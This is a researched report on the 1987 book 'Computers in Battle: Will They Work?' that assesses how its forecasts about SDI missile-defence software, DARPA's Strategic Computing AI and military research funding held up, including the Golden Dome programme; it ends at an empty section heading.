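# "Computers in Battle: Will They Work?" (1987) and how its forecasts about military computing held up

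## The book, its authors and what they predicted

*Computers in Battle: Will They Work?* (1987) is a collection of eleven essays on the military use of computers. David Bellin and Gary Chapman edited it for Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a US organisation of computer scientists and engineers who worried that computers were making nuclear war more likely. Its main targets were two government programmes of the 1980s. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed "Star Wars", was meant to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. Strategic Computing was meant to develop artificial intelligence and put it to use in the armed forces. The authors expected the software for each programme to be unreliable, dangerous or both.

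### The organisation behind it

CPSR began as an electronic discussion group that computer scientists from Stanford and Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center set up on Xerox's message system in October 1981, according to Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007*. Its members chose its name in 1982, incorporated it in 1983 and dissolved it in 2013. The book came out near the peak of CPSR's membership, which was 3,100 paying members in 21 chapters in 1988–89, according to Finn and DuPont's *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (2020).

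Early members disagreed about whether to argue that computerised warfare was wrong or that it would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, strongly favoured the technical case, and the group took as its model Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose members opposed nuclear war as doctors. The book's subtitle comes from that choice. The choice also made the book's case easier to disprove than a moral objection, which would stand even if the weapons worked.

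They were also arguing against their own interests. Military money dominated American computer science at the time, and Finn and DuPont report that some members lost professional opportunities over their stance. This rules out self-interest as their motive, though it doesn't show that they were right.

### The two programmes

President Ronald Reagan announced SDI on 23 March 1983, in a televised speech that called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Defense Department opened an office to run the programme in 1984. The plan was a layered defence that would use sensors and weapons on the ground and in orbit to attack missiles and warheads at each stage of their flight. Battle-management software would coordinate the layers by combining sensor data, identifying targets and assigning weapons to them during a battle. According to an account hosted by the Reagan Library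 (2025), initial funding was slightly less than the same technologies would have received as separate projects, though the administration planned for it to grow fast. Finn and DuPont give a total of $22 billion over eight years. Estimates in 1984 of the cost of a finished system ranged from $400 billion to $800 billion. The office had orders to keep its research within the 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union that limited missile defences. Nobody built the full system, and in 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the office and shifted its focus to defence against shorter-range missiles.

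Strategic Computing was a smaller program with a broader aim. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, set out the plan in *Strategic Computing* (1983). It wanted to develop a new generation of computers that could see, understand speech, plan and reason, and to prove them in three military applications: a driverless vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a planning system for an aircraft-carrier group. DARPA budgeted $50 million for 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986, and expected to spend about $600 million over the first five years. Only $48 million of the first $295 million was for the military applications. Most of the rest was for general computing technology and for tools and networks that researchers would share. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped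 funding, puts the extra spending between 1983 and 1993 at $1 billion.

The two programmes had separate managers and budgets, but they overlapped on missile defence. In its 1983 plan, DARPA described missile defence as an extreme case for computing because the system would have to react so quickly that people would probably have to rely almost completely on automation, even though the decisions would remain complex and unpredictable. DARPA concluded that the machines needed more intelligence. CPSR's members saw the same problem but thought nobody should give machines the job.

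### Eleven chapters

One of the contributors, Jon Jacky of the University of Washington, later posted the full table of contents to an internet discussion group on military matters. The list in Jacky (1989), in *Re: Computer enhancements of warfare*, runs as follows:

1. Severo Ornstein, a co-founder of CPSR who had worked on the SAGE air-defence system early in his career, opens the book with "a human overview" of computers in battle.
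2. Paul N. Edwards, who went on to write *The Closed World* (1997), about computers and Cold War politics, contributes a history of computers and weapons systems.
3. Gary Chapman, CPSR's first executive director and a former medic in the Army Special Forces, covers the new generation of high-technology weapons.
4. Alan Borning writes on computer reliability and nuclear war, with more than 140 references that Borning and colleagues had gathered over about five years.
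5. Eric Roberts, a later president of CPSR, and Steve Berlin, of its Boston chapter, take on SDI.
6. Jacky describes Strategic Computing, its sponsor and the quarrel over it.
7. David Parnas, a software engineer who had resigned from an SDI advisory panel, argues in "The Limits of Confidence" that there are limits to how far anyone can trust the software in weapons.
8. Tom Athanasiou considers artificial intelligence as a military technology.
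9. Lenny Siegel and John Markoff turn from weapons to industry, with an essay on high technology and an emerging "dual economy".
10. Clark Thomborson examines the role of military funding in academic computer science.
11. John Ladd closes with philosophical reflections on ends and means in war.

Parnas was an ally of CPSR, but according to Finn and DuPont, he did not share all of its objections to computers in nuclear weapons research. He argued against one particular system.

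Writers sometimes name Brian Cantwell Smith as a contributor too, but the table of contents that Jacky posted lists no essay by him. The confusion probably comes from Smith's "The Limits of Correctness", a separate 1985 paper on a closely related subject. It concerns the gap between a program's specification, a precise statement of what the program should do, and the world in which people use it. Program verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, does not close that gap.

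The full text of the book is hard to find online, but several of its authors had already written on the same subjects. Jacky published an article on SDI's software in *The Atlantic* in June 1985, Parnas wrote a series of short papers that year, and Borning had been writing about computers and nuclear war since 1984. This earlier work is good evidence of what each author believed, but it doesn't establish what each one wrote in 1987, so the dates matter when an argument comes from it.

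### Four kinds of claim

The forecasts fall into four kinds, and each needs a different test.

**SDI's software could never earn justified confidence.** Parnas, and Roberts and Berlin, argued that nobody could have good grounds, before the system was needed, to believe that it would work. This is easy to misread as a prediction that the software would fail. Reliability is how often a system does what is needed under real conditions of use, and a missile shield could work perfectly when needed even if nobody had good reason to expect it to. Finn and DuPont recount that CPSR told its volunteer speakers in 1987 that nobody could properly test SDI and that an unexpected form of attack might defeat it.

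The best evidence against the claim would be a large battle-management system that performed about as well in its first real battle as its builders had said it would, against an enemy trying to fool it. One successful interception would not refute the claim. Systems that passed their tests and then failed in combat for unforeseen reasons would support it. Smaller defences against fewer missiles are weaker evidence, because the authors worried more about larger systems.

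**Artificial intelligence would not deliver dependable weapons.** Jacky and Athanasiou wrote the chapters closest to this forecast, which has a modest version and an ambitious one. The modest version concerns the techniques of the 1980s, above all the expert system, a program that applies rules of thumb collected from human specialists. It holds up well if DARPA's demonstrations never became weapons that soldiers could rely on. The ambitious version covers any artificial intelligence, and a single class of autonomous weapon with a good record in messy, unfamiliar conditions would seriously weaken it. Ornstein, Smith and Lucy Suchman had taken a position between the two in 1984. They argued that such systems may act wrongly in situations nobody anticipated and that people should therefore keep them away from decisions with potentially devastating consequences, an argument that even an excellent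 driverless truck would not refute.

**Automated warning and decision could cause a catastrophe.** Borning's chapter is the main one on this forecast. The fear was greatest for launch-on-warning, the practice of firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack and before any warhead has exploded, because it leaves people only minutes to notice a mistake. Since the claim is only that a catastrophe could happen, an accidental nuclear war would have proved it, but the absence of one doesn't disprove it. If the chance of such a war had been 1% in every year since the book came out, the chance of getting through the 39 years to 2026 without one would be 0.99^39, or about 68%. At 5% a year it would be about 14%. The absence of an accidental nuclear war is therefore decent evidence against a very high risk, but almost no evidence against a smaller one that would still be well worth removing.

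The remaining evidence is from false alarms, which support the claim if they came close to a launch that somebody stopped by luck or by going against procedure, and count against the claim if several independent checks caught them with plenty of time left.

**Military money would distort research and industry.** Siegel and Markoff made this case for the economy, and Thomborson looked at the universities. Supporters of Strategic Computing hoped it would change computer science research for generations, and Finn and DuPont remark that this was exactly what CPSR feared. The forecast holds up only if researchers dropped promising civilian work to follow the money, or if civilian industry lost people and ideas to weapons contracts. It would look weak if the grants mostly paid for general tools that civilians then adopted. That outcome is at least plausible, because five-sixths of DARPA's early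 budget went to things other than the military applications. This is probably the hardest of the four forecasts to score, because nobody can observe what computer science would have become with a different funder.

### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Much of what *Computers in Battle* predicted about SDI was conditional on someone building the system. The US never deployed it, so nobody found out whether its software would have worked. The cancellation alone doesn't show that the critics were right, because programmes end for many reasons, and the Soviet Union, whose missiles SDI was meant to stop, had ceased to exist two years before SDI ended. The fair way to judge these forecasts is to look at the most similar systems that people did build.

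The claims about Strategic Computing and about military money have no such excuse. DARPA ran the programme and spent the money.

The table of contents, Jacky's descriptions of the book and the press coverage give no dates or probabilities for its predictions, which makes them harder to score, though a chapter may contain some that these sources do not mention. DARPA was more specific about timing. It expected its machine intelligence to emerge "during the coming decade", which means by about 1993, so the sceptics' case against it can be checked against that date.

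### Reception

The trade press noticed the book within months. In *Star Wars*, a *Computerworld* column of 30 November, Newquist (1987) named it as one of two inspirations, the other being a run of broken household machines. Harvey Newquist was a consultant on artificial intelligence, so he was writing as an insider. He endorsed the book's doubts about SDI and repeated its point that nobody could test the system under real conditions before it was needed. But he made the argument cruder by writing that the Pentagon's plan called for "perfect computers", a standard no weapon meets. The book's claim about justified confidence is stronger because it requires only good grounds for trusting the system. Newquist also gave a date for his forecast, which is hard to find in accounts of the book. He thought a complete system could be in space within ten years, though it might not work. No such system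 was in space by 1997.

Peace groups publicized the book. *Bookshelf*, a column in the bulletin of the Canadian group Science for Peace, ran a short notice that singled out Parnas's chapter.

In 1989 Jacky recommended the book to a reader who wanted to know about computers in weapons, and disclosed having written one of its chapters. Jacky called it "extremely thoroughly researched", with the best bibliography on the subject, but also "quite partisan", and warned that many in the discussion group might find it too political and philosophical, with no detailed technical descriptions of existing weapons. None of the eleven chapter titles suggests a defence of SDI or Strategic Computing. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* (2023), Jacky still describes the chapter on Strategic Computing as an account of "blustering" officials and of "apologists" among the computer scientists. A reader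 in 1987 would have needed another source for the best case for either programme.

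## Can missile-defence software be trusted before it is used?

On 28 June 1985 David Parnas resigned from the panel that advised the SDI office on battle-management computing. He had come to doubt the project after the panel's first meeting. Mohr (1985) reported in the *New York Times* article *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* that the office paid each of the nine panel members $1,000 a day. Parnas was hard to dismiss as a peace campaigner because he was a consultant to the Office of Naval Research, had helped develop the battle computer program for the Navy's A-7 fighter-bomber, and said he had no objection to weapons development in general.

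Parnas sent eight short essays with his letter and published them in full later that year in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). This section has to rely on them in place of his 1987 chapter in *Computers in Battle*, "Computers in Weapons: The Limits of Confidence".

### Why software is harder to trust than a bridge

Most traditional engineering deals with things that change smoothly. If a beam holds ten tonnes and also holds twenty, an engineer can be fairly sure it will hold fifteen. Parnas described this smoothness using continuous functions, in which a small change in input always causes a correspondingly small change in output. Continuity lets engineers learn a lot from a few tests.

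Digital systems have no such continuity, because one changed bit can send a program down a completely different path. This mattered little before computers, when digital devices had so few possible states that engineers could test them all. Computer hardware has far more states, but manufacturers build it from many copies of a few small circuits and can test each kind of circuit exhaustively. Software also has an enormous number of states, but very little repetition.

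Testing every combination of conditions a program might face quickly becomes impractical as the number of conditions grows. A program whose behaviour depends on 40 independent yes-or-no conditions has about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible combinations. At a thousand tests a second, trying them all would take about 35 years, and each further condition would double the time.

Parnas had spent years showing the Navy how to divide software into small modules and describe each one in mathematical logic. He reported that these methods reduced errors but did not eliminate them. According to him, most software becomes good enough through trial and error. Companies release a program once new bugs appear slowly enough to satisfy managers, and users then find the rest.

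### Six features of battle-management software

Parnas listed six features of the software SDI would need, and drew a consequence from each.

1. Nobody can know before the battle how the enemy's warheads and decoys will behave. Programmers must assume something about them in order to write the code that recognises targets and filters out noise, and an enemy who changes them on the day can make those assumptions fatally wrong.
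2. Nobody can predict which computers, sensors and links will still be working, because the attacker will try to destroy or jam them. Parnas had seen programs survive the loss of parts only where the failures were rare, independent of each other and familiar from experience, and where the system had spare capacity and could afford to miss a deadline. SDI met none of these conditions.
3. Nobody can test the system under realistic conditions before it is needed. Even a minor change to the software of a military aircraft goes through ground tests and then flight tests close to battle conditions, and bugs still turn up in combat.
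4. There is no time for repairs. The armed forces used to send programmers out to Navy ships by helicopter to fix software, and in Vietnam people left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile attack might last 30 minutes.
5. The deadlines are absolute. Engineers normally guarantee them by working out a schedule for the worst case in advance, but here the amount of computing depends on what the enemy launches, so nobody knows what the worst case is.
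6. The system would be larger than any earlier software project, and its parts would keep changing. Each sensor and weapon would have its own large program, which its makers would revise independently for years after deployment.

The third feature matters most to the argument. The others are mainly reasons to expect errors, and plenty of successful software starts out full of errors. People normally find and fix them by using the software, but a missile shield gets no realistic use before an actual attack.

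### Will it fail, or will nobody know?

Parnas made two claims that are easy to confuse. Sometimes he wrote that such a system could not be built. He said that he could not build it himself even with unlimited resources, and he did not expect the next 20 years of research to change that, so his forecast ran to 2005. But he drew a narrower conclusion from the six features, which was that the builders would "never be able to believe, with any confidence" that they had succeeded.

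In messages collected in August 1985 in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (Neumann, 1985), John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, objected that no accepted principle of computer science shows that a program of this kind cannot be written and debugged. He suspected that the critics were lending the authority of their field to a political cause. Parnas replied that he held "a much weaker and safer position": nobody could know that the program had been debugged, or that its specification was the right one. McCarthy was right that nobody had proved such a program impossible, but Parnas's claim didn't depend on such a proof.

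The narrower claim is still enough to defeat Reagan's stated goal. *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (Parnas, 1986) argues in its abstract that the United States could not abandon deterrence, the threat of nuclear retaliation, for a shield it didn't trust. Even if the shield would have worked, the country would have kept its nuclear missiles if nobody believed in it.

This report has to use another message in Neumann's collection in place of Eric Roberts and Steve Berlin's chapter on SDI. The message gives a version of CPSR's case from two years earlier. Peter Karp, defending "CPSR's approach" against McCarthy, accepted that theory did not rule out a correct program. He asked instead how likely experienced professionals thought it was that existing methods would produce software reliable enough for the job, when a bug could leave cities open to attack. His argument relies on professional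 judgement rather than on the nature of software, as Parnas's did. It is therefore more modest, but an engineer who has had better experiences with large systems could reasonably disagree.

### The replies

The first answer came from Commander James Offutt, the SDI official to whom Parnas had addressed his letter. He told Mohr it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not be reliable, but said the programme existed to find better ones and that computer simulation could provide realistic tests. Simulation would help with overloaded computers and broken links. It would help much less with unknown targets, because the people who write the simulator have to guess what the enemy will do, and they may make the same wrong guesses as the people who write the battle software.

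Martin Moore, a software analyst who worked on the system that destroys errant rockets at Cape Canaveral, gave a better reply in Neumann's forum. He said that engineers could not fully test that system either, because a full test would mean blowing up a missile, and yet the risk of failure was acceptably low. His example shows that people can reasonably trust some software without a full test. But the Cape Canaveral system follows rockets that its own side built, and nobody is trying to fool it, so it avoids the first two of Parnas's problems.

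The panel that Parnas had left, the Eastport Study Group, published its own answer in December 1985. *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that the software was within reach of technology that could be developed "within the next several years". But the panel conceded that software of this size would always contain errors, that no full-scale test was possible short of war, and that neither artificial intelligence nor mathematical proof would be sufficient alone. It also judged most of the designs it had seen to be unworkable. The contractors had chosen the sensors and weapons first and treated battle management as an extra that would come to less than 5% of the total cost.

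The Eastport Study Group proposed designing the system and its software together and making the parts depend less on each other. Satellites would form local battle groups that could act alone, while a central command kept overall authority. In some cases tight coordination, such as ensuring that no two weapons fired at the same target, improved performance by only about 20%, so the designers could give up much of it with little loss.

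This would also help with testing. The panel argued that the United States had never tested its nuclear missile force at full scale either, but trusted it because one missile's failure doesn't usually cause another's. If a type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about the same proportion in war. If the battle groups were equally independent, engineers could test a few and infer how the whole system would perform.

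I think this is the best reply anyone gave to Parnas, but it depends on the failures being independent, and copies of the same program share the same mistakes. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting a warhead. If misses are independent, four interceptors will stop it with probability 1 − 0.2^4, or 99.8%. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the enemy has a decoy that fools the software in all of them. The probability then falls to about 90%, and extra interceptors cannot raise it above that. A decentralised design therefore helps with lost links, heavy loads and sheer size, but hardly at all with unknown targets. The panel also said it lacked the expertise to judge how far to plan for attacks on the defence itself.

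Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day with the panel that August, came away with mixed feelings. In the trip report that Neumann published, Horning called the members neither fools nor charlatans. One proposal was to put the software in orbit five or ten years before the weapons and watch how it ran, but someone objected that this would not test the parts that mattered. Horning told the panel that every tenfold increase in the size of a program brings a new set of problems, so a million-line prototype would reveal little about a ten-million-line system. One estimate for SDI was 24.61 million lines, although the panel had no respect for it. Horning would not say that such software was impossible, but he expected its builders to sacrifice reliability, because people notice it least before a system goes into service.

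The Eastport Study Group's most important change was to the goal. It did not expect any defence deployed in the 1990s to be "near-perfect", but it thought an early system would be worth having if it made Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed. This goal requires much less of the software, because the attacker only has to think the shield might work, whereas Reagan's goal required the defender to be confident that it would. Parnas's argument doesn't rule out the smaller goal, but a country with such a shield still needs its nuclear missiles.

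Twenty years later, Mark Halpern, a programmer who had once worked for Lockheed's missile company, argued more broadly in *Buggy Software and Missile Defense* (2005) that software is the most dependable tool ever made, because it never wears out and always gives the same output for the same input under the same conditions. He argued that programs have bugs because customers won't pay to remove them. He guessed that a thoroughly debugged copy of Microsoft Word would have cost nearly $2,000 instead of about $200, and argued that a government defending itself against nuclear attack could afford debugging that thorough.

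Halpern's argument is persuasive about careless programming but misses the harder problem. Software that always gives identical outputs for identical inputs can still fail when the enemy chooses inputs that nobody foresaw, and money can't buy a specification of weapons that an enemy is keeping secret. His argument about the system's purpose is stronger. He accepted that no test could be fully realistic, and asked only for a system likely enough to work to deter a rational enemy, with "a reasonable chance" of stopping an irrational one. He also had in mind countries such as North Korea, with a few missiles and perhaps no good decoys. Halpern and Parnas can both be right, because they were discussing different missile defences.

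### What the United States built instead

SDI never settled the argument. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush narrowed its goal to stopping limited strikes of up to about 200 warheads, and in 1993 the Clinton administration ended it. When the 20 years in Parnas's forecast ended in 2005, no system on SDI's scale existed.

The United States did build the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, which launches interceptors from Alaska and California at warheads in space. It grew out of a Clinton-era programme that began flight-testing interceptors in 1997, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. Defense Daily's *MDA Tests New Three-Stage Booster For Missile Defense System* (2021) describes its aim as stopping a small number of missiles from an opponent like North Korea.

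The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system has a mediocre test record. Its interceptors have hit their targets in a little over half of their attempts since 1999. The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the system, counted 92 hits in 112 attempts (82%) by 2021, but that total includes several shorter-range systems. The ground-based interceptors first hit an intercontinental-class target in 2017, in a test that the agency's director called realistic, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*. Wasserbly's *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says* describes the first salvo test, in 2019, which fired two interceptors at one target. In December 2023 an upgraded interceptor hit an intermediate-range missile, according to the U.S. Army's *100th Missile Defense Brigade integral to MDA flight test*.

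These tests are very different from a battle, and the agency has sometimes deployed equipment before completing them. It installed a major new radar in Alaska in late 2021 before anyone had verified that the radar could trigger the interceptors. The radar first tracked a live target resembling an intercontinental missile in June 2025 (Breaking Defense, *Missile Defense Agency's long range radar tracks ICBM test target*, 2025). Hardware has also caused problems. Motor trouble delayed the replacement interceptor by 18 months, and it was still awaiting a design review in August 2026 (Novelly, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*, 2026).

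The ground-based system avoids some of Parnas's six problems because it is small. It has to handle only a few incoming missiles, which limits the computing load and makes the processing deadlines manageable, and its software has far fewer parts to coordinate. Engineers have also had years to fix faults between tests. But the decoys a real enemy would use remain unknown, and nobody has ever fired the system in combat.

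Regional defences, which stop shorter-range missiles, have been used often in combat. Patriot had a deadly software failure in 1991, but the later record is much better. In April 2024 Israel, the United States and their partners shot down nearly all of the roughly 300 drones and missiles that Iran launched at Israel. In June 2025 Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in 12 days, and the defenders stopped most of those they tried to intercept, though a few dozen got through. Most of these figures come from the defenders, so the figures deserve some caution.

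This record is evidence against the view that complex software can't work in battle at all. It is weaker evidence against Parnas, because his third and fourth problems don't apply to regional defences. These defences are used repeatedly, so crews learn what the enemy's missiles look like and engineers correct the software between attacks, which is how Parnas said software becomes reliable. Defenders can also survive the failures they learn from, because a conventional warhead that gets through may destroy a building, not a whole city as a nuclear one might.

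### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, a shield against missile attack on the United States, is the nearest thing to a revival of SDI. President Donald Trump's order of January 2025 called for defences against every kind of missile attack, including those by equally strong powers. The first stage is much less ambitious. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said that this stage's priority was to stop an attack by a "rogue nation" or a surprise strike on the country's leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). It will connect mostly existing systems by 2028. A second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technologies such as directed-energy weapons. SDI's goals shrank in much the same way, though Golden Dome's shrank faster, in under two years.

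The programme office seems to have taken the Eastport panel's advice about software. Guetlein has called command and control the project's "secret sauce", and its first large tests, in summer 2026, concentrated on it. One took place in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Guetlein's deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, said the tests were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, over the greatest distances the programme had tried, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). He also described the architecture as "disaggregated", which sounds a lot like the loose coordination the panel wanted in 1985.

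It is hard to say how well the tests went. Marcia Holmes, another senior official in the programme, said in November that the command-and-control system had "passed with flying colors", but the office has released few details, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Outsiders can't conclude much from a pass without knowing what would have counted as a failure. Gibson promised bigger and more complex tests over the following year, if Congress paid for them.

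The program's funding and cost are uncertain. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, but for fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested only $398 million through the normal budget and $17.1 billion through a special bill that may never pass. In November Senate appropriators proposed adding $9.4 billion to the normal budget instead and demanded an independent cost estimate, DefenseScoop reported. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would do everything in Trump's order. The Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on its design, according to the Arms Control Association.

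The Senate draft also includes $32 billion for interceptors and an additional $170 million for air and missile defence software, according to the summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. Other budget lines probably fund software too, which would make the true ratio less lopsided.

A full-scale test of Golden Dome's first stage could come reasonably close to an attack by a country with few missiles. The Pentagon could fire several targets with decoys at once, without warning the crews, and jam some of the links, though this would be expensive and the decoys would still be American guesses. Nobody can rehearse a defence against hundreds of Russian or Chinese warheads, and the space-based interceptors intended for the later system would bring back all six of Parnas's problems. In August 2026 twelve contractors passed the first of four milestones in the interceptor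 programme, with ground tests of components. The next milestone, with flights due to begin in 2027, requires them to launch an interceptor to a chosen point in space.

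## Would artificial intelligence make dependable weapons?

Ordinary programs cope badly with an enemy who does something new. This weakness worried Parnas, and DARPA designed Strategic Computing partly to address it. DARPA's 1983 plan gave the example of an automatic tracking radar that had failed in a recent conflict. The other side, which owned the same radar, sent in groups of four aircraft that split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The fix was simple, but the crews could not make it themselves. Programmers at home had to write and test new software and send it out by air, which took several days even as an emergency.

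DARPA expected expert systems to do better. An expert system keeps its rules separate from the rest of the program, so someone could add a rule about splitting formations without rewriting everything else. It can also show its users which rules led to a decision.

### What DARPA planned to build

Clint Kelly, a DARPA manager, helped to outline the programme's three military applications. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the applications drew on abilities that the research seemed likely to produce and were meant to interest the armed services.

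The Army's autonomous land vehicle would scout up to 50 km across open country at speeds of up to 60 km/h. It would plan a route from a digital map, steer around obstacles and report any targets it found. DARPA estimated that navigation alone would take 6,500 rules and that the computer would have to apply 7,000 rules a second. Expert systems at the time averaged 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. Computer vision was even further behind. One university's robot needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved down a corridor.

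The Air Force's pilot's associate would monitor the aircraft for faults, suggest tactics and take spoken orders in a cockpit where noise could reach 115 decibels. The Navy's battle-management system would infer the enemy's intentions, simulate possible responses, explain which looked best and write the orders for whichever one the carrier group's commander chose. DARPA estimated the Navy system's size at about 20,000 rules.

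DARPA also set goals with target dates for the abilities these machines would need. The table lists the first and last goals for three of these abilities, by US fiscal year.

| Ability | First goal | Last goal |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 1986: recognise simple terrain and crude objects | 1992: carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings |
| Speech | 1986: recognise 100 words from one known speaker in severe noise | 1992: recognise sentences from any speaker, with a 10,000-word vocabulary, in moderate noise |
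| Written language | 1986: understand some commands and database queries | 1993: understand streams of text and help several users plan |

### The case against rules of thumb

Jacky's chapter on Strategic Computing was partly about politics. In a later summary, Jacky credits DARPA with a central role in launching American computer science and describes the tensions that arose when a "formerly benevolent sponsor of generic research became militant and politicized". The chapter also covered the extravagant predictions people were making for artificial intelligence.

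The technical argument here comes from Parnas's 1985 essays. Athanasiou's chapter on artificial intelligence and Chapman's on new weapons dealt with related subjects, but their arguments may differ.

Parnas distinguished two meanings of "artificial intelligence". Some people use it for a set of problems, those that once took human intelligence to solve. Others use it for a set of techniques, in which programmers ask experts for their rules of thumb and write a program that follows them. A speech recogniser based on probability theory is artificial intelligence in the first sense but not the second. Parnas had seen outstanding work on the problems but found no common method in it that would carry over to missile defence, and he thought the rule-based techniques were dangerous.

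Parnas's reason was that the rules people give when asked turn out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. Programmers then add a new rule whenever they find a case the old ones don't handle, until nobody understands the program well enough to predict its behaviour. "One never knows when the program will fail," he wrote.

DARPA and Parnas drew opposite conclusions about the habit of fixing programs by adding rules. Parnas distrusted patches like the quick extra rule that would have saved the radar. A rule for following aircraft that split up might interfere with a rule for ignoring decoys, and with thousands of rules nobody could check every combination.

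Parnas also complained that enthusiasts always cited the same working expert system, a program that chose configurations for VAX computers, and said he had read that it had become a maintenance nightmare. The complaint was a little unfair, since DARPA listed several others, including programs for medical diagnosis, oil-well analysis and locomotive maintenance, though it didn't say how many people outside the research teams relied on them. His point about missile defence was stronger, because an expert system needs an expert to copy, and he doubted that any human could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight.

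Parnas was just as doubtful about automatic programming, in which a person describes what a program should do and a computer writes it. He traced the idea back to a paper from the 1940s, when it meant little more than having a machine punch the right holes in a paper tape. Since then, he argued, the phrase had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers already had. He expected no drastic gain in reliability, because people make mistakes in descriptions just as they do in programs. For SDI it would be "no help at all", since nobody knew enough about the enemy's weapons to write a reliable description.

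### What DARPA got

The land vehicle made progress but fell far short of the plan. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, built it with eight wheels and a height of ten feet. Roland and Shiman recount that in May 1985 it followed about a kilometre of road in just under 18 minutes, roughly walking pace. In the summer of 1987 it became the first autonomous vehicle to drive cross-country on a route it had planned itself, avoiding gullies, bushes and steep slopes. That November it averaged 14 km/h on a road, with a top speed of 20 km/h, and steered around plastic rubbish bins at up to 8 km/h. DARPA cancelled it in April 1988, before it was due to handle complex terrain and reconnaissance.

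Its vision was unreliable in the way the critics would have expected. Results changed from day to day with the light. Shadows, patches of new asphalt and dirt on the road all caused errors. The University of Maryland wrote one road-following program for flat ground and another for hills, but the second failed on curves. Another version handled curves but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. In 1991, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who had built a rival vehicle called Navlab, still thought no single vision program could deal with every road.

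The Air Force's project produced useful parts. In 1986 DARPA chose two teams, led by Lockheed and McDonnell, to build competing versions of the pilot's associate, in which five expert systems would work together. By 1987 Texas Instruments had put a 200-word speech recogniser in F-16 fighters for pilots to test. But Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing never delivered a working pilot's associate or the land vehicle.

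The Navy benefited most. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, an expert system called FRESH tracked which ships were ready for duty and helped to assign them. By 1987 the Navy used it routinely, and it could do in 90 minutes what took the staff 15 hours. This is good evidence that rule-based programs could be dependable enough for some military work. However, FRESH was one of five expert systems planned for the headquarters, and by the end of 1987 work had not begun on the fourth and fifth, or on the simulator meant to predict the outcome of a campaign. A separate system aboard the carrier *Carl Vinson* showed promise but couldn't keep up with events.

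Speech recognition also did well. By 1987 Carnegie Mellon had a system that recognised 1,000 words with 95% accuracy, though it took ten times as long as the speech itself. It relied mainly on statistics, so it was close to the kind of artificial intelligence that Parnas had praised.

### Why the parts did not connect

DARPA had expected the applications to guide the research. Engineers would discover what a vehicle needed, researchers would invent it, and the next version would use it. But DARPA hired the vehicle's builders before most of the researchers. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology received its vision contract in August 1985, three months after the vehicle's first public run.

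The public runs made matters worse. Martin Marietta could not risk an embarrassing failure, so it chose safe, existing technology and wrote software for the next demonstration. One obstacle-avoidance program worked only on roads, so its makers couldn't test it in a car park. Researchers who wanted to try riskier ideas had trouble getting time on the vehicle, and their software wouldn't run on its computers without a lot of extra work. Carnegie Mellon, which had agreed to combine everyone's vision software, eventually decided it was easier to write its own.

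Some insiders blamed budget cuts instead. Between January and August 1986, the year's budget for new computer designs fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million, and the land vehicle and battle-management projects did not get all the parallel computers they had expected. Faster machines would have helped the vehicle, which at first moved faster than it could process its camera images, but they would not have produced one program that worked on every kind of road.

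Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in late 1987, agreed with much of the sceptics' case. He thought machine intelligence was possible in principle but that the existing methods would not scale up, however much DARPA spent. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon. By 1989 he had cut the office's budget for artificial intelligence and robotics from $47 million to less than $31 million. One of his programme managers, Robert Simpson, objected, listing more than 80 systems in use or at the prototype stage. Both had a point, since a method can be useful in 80 narrow jobs without leading to general machine intelligence.

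The most famous success came at the end of the programme, when American forces used DART, a DARPA-funded planning tool, to schedule transport during the Gulf War of 1991. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that DART handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo at a time and took hours to produce plans that used to take weeks. DARPA said that DART alone had more than repaid its 30 years of spending on artificial intelligence. That is the funder's own estimate, but nobody seriously disputes that the tool was useful.

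DART and FRESH both worked with information about America's own forces, and people could check the results before acting on them. Neither had to recognise an enemy who was trying to hide. They are good evidence that artificial intelligence had some use to the armed forces, but they provide little evidence about whether it would make dependable weapons.

### Did the money distort research?

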